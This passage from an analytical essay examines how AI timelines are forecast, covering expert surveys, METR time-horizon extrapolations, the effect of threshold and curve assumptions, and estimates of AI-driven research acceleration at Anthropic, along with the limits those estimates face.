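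Both dates were later in the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. Framing the same definition differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the date for tasks moved in the year between the surveys. Someone comparing two surveys with different framings could therefore mistake a change in wording for a change in opinion.

Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Digest asked about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers," nearly the same definition as in the AI Impacts question that produced the 2047 forecast. Half of its respondents expected such machines by 2030. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's posts and newsletter, and three-quarters of all respondents saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. They answered more than a year after the researchers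 AI Impacts surveyed, so the 17-year gap reflects both differences between the groups and the effect of newer models.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, even under definitions that require robotics. Sarma and colleagues think this shift is stronger evidence because surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. But survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters read about the same model releases, so their forecasts are less independent than they look.

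Some newer surveys include questions about narrower or conditional targets. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, if models achieved certain hypothetical results. Conditional questions separate disagreement about how good models will be from disagreement about what would follow, whereas a forecast of a single AGI date combines the two. However, the samples are too small to represent either group.

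In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 28 years before that median, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems. This is strong evidence that the researchers misjudged mathematics. It is weaker evidence about their 2047 estimate for every task, which includes work where models have improved much less.

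### Which forecasts people remember

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* concludes that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies was too cautious. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Five had reached their dates by August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses include AI making radiologists obsolete and AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These misses are compatible with most people being too cautious, though they may suggest the opposite, because predictions usually get attention by being extreme, while a panel also records cautious forecasts that get little attention.

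The choice of events can also bias a forecasting record. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six AI models to date scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Every model's dates were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and by three years for GPT-4o. But the test included only advances that had already happened, which can make even an accurate forecaster's dates look too late. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of 100 advances is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. About 20 will arrive in the first two years. If only those 20 are scored, the forecaster's average date of five years will look much too late for all of them.

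Long-range AI forecasts have the same problem. In 2026 nobody can show that a median of 2047 is too early, but a sudden breakthrough could show that it is too late. Sarma and colleagues also point out that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to establish whether its probabilities are reliable. Checking whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time requires dozens of separate events, and the arrival of AGI is at most one event for each definition of AGI.

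Far more forecasts of benchmark scores have been settled, but most cover only a year or two and share a cause of error. The backtest from 2024, Todd's predictions in 2025 and Cotra's in January 2026 were all too low at least partly because progress had sped up beyond the trend in the older data, so they are closer to one error than to three separate ones. The speed-up is a good reason to give the recent trend more weight when predicting next year's scores, but a single change of pace can't show whether the next will be a speed-up or a slowdown.

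## What an extrapolation has to assume

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people who predict the course of history often mistake trends for laws. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he explained that a law of nature holds at all times and places, while a trend is a historical fact about one place and period. Population growth is a trend, and Popper pointed out that even a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade.

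Popper thought trends could support predictions, but he objected to forecasters who extend a trend without asking what sustains it. A population, for example, grows as long as births and arrivals outnumber deaths and departures. A demographer who knows this can predict continued growth if those conditions hold, and can watch for signs that they won't. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a trend of this kind rather than a law.

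AI scores have risen while companies bought more computing power, gathered more training data, found better algorithms and hired more researchers. None of these inputs has to keep growing at the same rate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says growth could slow as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment, recruiting or energy. It also offers a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, METR's time horizon data, which start in 2019, would justify extending the long-run trend about seven years and the faster trend since 2024 less than three.

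Revenue shows how a condition that a trend depends on can stop holding. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031, and over $400 trillion a year later. Growth has to slow by about then, whatever happens to AI.

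Improvements in algorithms are harder to extrapolate because they depend on future discoveries. Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could say today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. This rules out describing next year's best training method in detail, but forecasters can still estimate how much methods will improve on average, and such estimates have often been useful. However, an average based on past discoveries can't show whether or when an unusually important one will come.

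### From a line to a date

A forecaster needs six things to turn a line into a date, and can check only some of them.

| Step | What the forecaster can check | What the forecaster has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Name the target | Whether other people would agree that it had happened | That this event is the one that matters |
| Choose a measure | Whether it has tracked similar work so far | That it will keep doing so at higher levels |
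| Set a threshold | Whether models that score higher do more of the target task | That the target arrives at that score |
| Choose a curve | How well each curve predicts scores left out of the fit | That the same curve holds for years to come |
| Allow for changed conditions | How fast spending, chips and research labor are growing now | How fast they will grow later |
| Allow for changed tests | How the same models score on the old and new versions | That tests nobody has built yet will fit the same scale |

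The choice of curve is the easiest assumption to check, at least over short periods. Epoch AI checked it by comparing eight kinds of curve against later models' scores. The threshold is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe which score corresponds to a target until a model reaches that target.

Costa began his audit intending to forecast AI milestones, but found that he couldn't do so from the public record without strong extra assumptions, even for milestones he could define well. Of the 71 substantive measurements in his sample, 52 came from METR's time horizon program. By a standard index of concentration, the sample was no more diverse than one drawn equally from two sources. A flaw in METR's method would therefore affect most of the evidence, and little other evidence could reveal it.

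Tests also become too easy for newer models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* noted in 2025 that nobody could forecast scores on the benchmarks of 2027, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough for that year's models. Older tests were a poor guide to newer ones. Someone watching speech recognition scores in 2013 could have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

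### How much the threshold matters

In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, the forecast for an automated coder starts from METR's time horizon trend. The forecasters extend the trend until it reaches the horizon they think such an AI would need, a threshold they call a guess. In the post that introduced the model, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

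The thresholds in use really were that far apart. Kokotajlo's was three years of human work until April 2026, when he lowered it to one, while the model's median was 125 years. The difference between 3 and 125 years is

log₂(125 / 3) = 5.4 doublings

which takes 19 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 38 months if it doubles every seven. The next table turns these thresholds into dates. It starts from an 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026, roughly that of Claude Mythos Preview, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

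| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.0 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| 3 years | 10.6 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |
| 125 years | 15.9 | Early 2031 | Mid-2035 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than six years apart, though all six dates start from the same test result. More test results could narrow the gap between the columns by showing which doubling time is right, but they would do much less to narrow the gap between the rows. METR would struggle to measure even a one-year horizon, since it would have to pay people to spend a year on each task, and no single person could finish a task that takes 125 years.

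A forecaster could look for other evidence about the threshold, such as how much coding a company's engineers still do themselves as the horizon grows. If the engineers had stopped writing code by the time the horizon reached a month, a threshold of 125 years would look far too high.

### How the shape of the curve changes the date

These dates assume that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that the first takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

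T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If d is seven months and r is 0.9, the second doubling takes 6.3 months and the third takes 5.7. Any number of doublings takes less than 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in early 2032. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the horizon never becomes infinite.

| Length of each doubling | Time to a 3-year horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon | Difference |
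|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 3.9 years | 4.7 years | 10 months |
| Same as the last | 6.2 years | 9.3 years | 38 months |
| 10% longer than the last | 10.1 years | 20.8 years | Almost 11 years |

The choice of threshold matters enormously on the slowing curve but hardly at all on the accelerating one, because the last doublings there happen so quickly. After a year, the horizons on the two curves would differ by only about 9%, and after two years by a factor of 1.9. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement, since the upper bound of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the lower bound. Combining many models gives a more precise trend than any one of them, but curves that reach the threshold in very different decades can still look alike for a long time.

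The AI Futures Project has a theoretical reason for preferring shrinking doubling times. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, no finite horizon will describe it, so the curve must at some point rise to infinity. This is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends, if AI does get that far. It is much less useful for forecasting the next few years, since the horizon could double steadily for a long time before growth speeds up.

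The assumption can change the forecast by years. When Kokotajlo made the growth purely exponential and left his other settings unchanged, his date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that the parameter for how doubling times change could by itself move the date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, so its assumptions are easier to examine, but they could still be wrong.

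Changes in assumptions also moved the AI Futures Project's dates more than new data did. Between April and December 2025, its model's date for a "superhuman coder," a target close to the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from expecting AI to help less with AI research before that point. Another two came from assuming slower growth in computing power and staff and from counting the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from new parameter values, and only 0.6 years of that came from a measured result, which was that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than expected.

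### AI as a cause of faster progress

By late 2026, one of the conditions behind the trend was changing, because AI was doing more of the research that produces new AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside attempt to measure the effect, put the speed-up at a factor of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. All of these figures depend on the assumption that a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement anywhere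 on the index.

When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case the industry-wide figure understates the improvement. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, forecasters have no good reason to apply the figure of 2 to every company.

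The range makes a large difference to forecast dates. Suppose a target is 28 points away on an index that rose by 14 points a year in METR's comparison period. At that pace, reaching the target would take two years. A speed-up of 1.3 cuts that to 18 months, a speed-up of 2 to a year, and a speed-up of 3 to eight months. The forecaster also has to apply the multiplier to the right baseline. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months comes partly from models that AI helped to build, so anyone who halved it to allow for AI's help would be counting some of that help twice.

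METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the speed-up is a judgment rather than a measurement. One of its researchers, Kwa (2026), tried to infer AI's contribution from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption about quality is especially doubtful, since agents can produce a lot of code that a careful engineer wouldn't have written.

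Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls on the company's internal chat, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's conclusions depended on material that Anthropic redacted from the report of about 100 pages. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose whether this was the case. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

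Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that helping competitors go faster would increase the risks METR is worried about. The concern is plausible, but it means that outsiders are less likely to see evidence for acceleration when that evidence is strong.

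Even the wording of a summary can change what readers take from it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. It said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader of the public version could easily have pictured a much smaller number.

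METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. Other people still need to be able to check the data.

Forecasters had considered large speed-ups unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle that question, because it concerns a different quantity and a smaller multiple, but it does make 8% look low.

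### Limits on compute and money

A speed-up in research labor doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A simple economic model makes the pace of progress proportional to

Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where L is research labor, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is the relative importance of labor. If labor and computing power matter equally, a is 0.5. Making everyone 12 times as productive then raises the pace by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, if computing power stays the same. If experiments matter more than labor, with a at 0.3, the factor is 2.1.

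Discoveries can also get harder to make. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, and that effort grows 1.5-fold a year, so efficiency doubles once a year. Then suppose AI makes research effort twice what it would have been at every later date. Efficiency doubles 1.7 times in the first year, 1.4 times in the second and 1.2 times in the third, and the pace keeps falling toward the old rate of one doubling a year. The company ends up about 1.7 years ahead of where it would have been, but it doesn't keep progressing at twice the speed. The AI Futures Project found that its April 2025 model had left out this effect by mistake.

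The pace can stay high if better AI keeps adding research effort, which in turn produces better AI. The AI Futures Project used its December model to simulate what would happen once AI could do all AI research, if the only further gains came from "research taste," the skill of choosing directions and experiments. With median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last, so the loop gradually slows. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the loop speeds up. These percentages reflect the forecasters' uncertainty about the settings, since nobody has observed fully automated AI research.

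OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as other obstacles shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, and the company linked the increase to wider use of its coding agent and to more computing power. An outsider can't tell from this how many extra experiments the coding agent would have made possible without the added computing power.

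METR saw no evidence that shortages of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas would seriously hold back Anthropic in the next 12 months. It changed its view several times during the investigation and said it wasn't confident in the conclusion. The finding is a reason to expect fast progress in 2027, but it can't support a forecast for 2030.

Companies need money to keep buying computing power, and trends in revenue are easy to misread. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. The combined growth rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising.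 But the combined rate couldn't pass tenfold unless Anthropic itself sped up, and someone who extended the sequence of 3.2, 4.7 and 8 would soon predict more than that.

People can also change the conditions on purpose. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the Greek king whose father brought about a prophecy by trying to prevent it. AI forecasts can have the opposite effect, leading people to act in ways that make them false. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If companies or governments act on such calls, AI may reach a target later than the trend implies, even if the forecast was right about everything else.

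### Forecasts without a general endpoint

Many forecasts don't need a threshold for general intelligence. For example, a forecaster can estimate when a model will reach an 80% time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tests without guessing what that horizon would allow a company to do. Starting again from four hours in April 2026, the horizon would need 3.3 doublings, so it would reach 40 hours in April 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling and in March 2028 at seven. The two dates are 11 months apart, compared with more than six years for the automated coder.

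Such a forecast still has to specify the version of the test, the tools a model may use and how METR will score the attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on whether it could keep its earlier reasoning, so that setting would have determined whether a forecast of "80% on ARC-AGI-3" was right. METR would also need enough tasks that take well over 40 hours to measure the result.

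A forecast about a specific piece of work is usually more useful than one about a score, but it is harder to tell whether it came true. OpenAI's "research intern" goal, for example, had a deadline but no required success rate. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic has already crossed it, although Anthropic had said in August that the speed-up was still less than twofold. A forecaster can reduce such disputes by specifying the tasks, the required success rate, how much human help is allowed and who will judge the result.

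Sarma and colleagues also recommend making forecasts conditional. It is more useful for a planner to know how the chance of something happening by 2030 would change if investment fell by half, or if governments limited the size of training runs, than to know only that the chance is 20%. A conditional forecast is close to what Popper thought a trend could support, since it states the conditions along with the prediction. If investment does fall by half, people can check the forecast made for that case instead of arguing about whether the original one was wrong.

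### The case for broad targets

Governments can't rely on narrow forecasts alone, because many of the effects they have to prepare for don't correspond to any single test. Suppose AI comes to do half of the work in each of 20 office occupations. A forecaster who asked when AI would fully automate each occupation would have nothing to report, yet employers might need far fewer people in all of them. An important ability might also appear in a field where nobody has built a test.

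Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to the scenarios that defense planners use. Planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how probable it is. They choose events that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and then work out what they would do. A broad description such as "AI that can do most economically valuable work" may be good enough for this purpose, even though it is too vague to put on a graph. Planners only need to know whether such AI could plausibly arrive within the time it would take to prepare, which is much less demanding than predicting a date.

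AI Snake Oil objects that even a broad target can mislead planners. Products that automate most tasks may arrive at very different times in different sectors, so a plan based on a single arrival date could come too late for some workers and much too early for others. This is a good argument against using a single date. Planners can address it by treating each sector separately, while still considering what would happen if several changed at once.

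Sarma and colleagues propose linking broad scenarios to specific signs that a plan should be reconsidered. Their examples include AI completing multiweek software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are easier to recognize than general intelligence, though someone would still have to decide how to measure half of AI research. A government might wait for such a sign before doing anything, which is dangerous because, if progress is fast, there may be little time between the sign and the effects. Work that takes years, such as training inspectors, therefore has to start earlier.

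People who accept the same evidence can still give different odds. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project concluded that a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance not far below 50% and thinks a plan should work whether or not it happens that year. Both consider the chance far too high to ignore, so a government can decide whether to have such a plan without knowing which of them is right.
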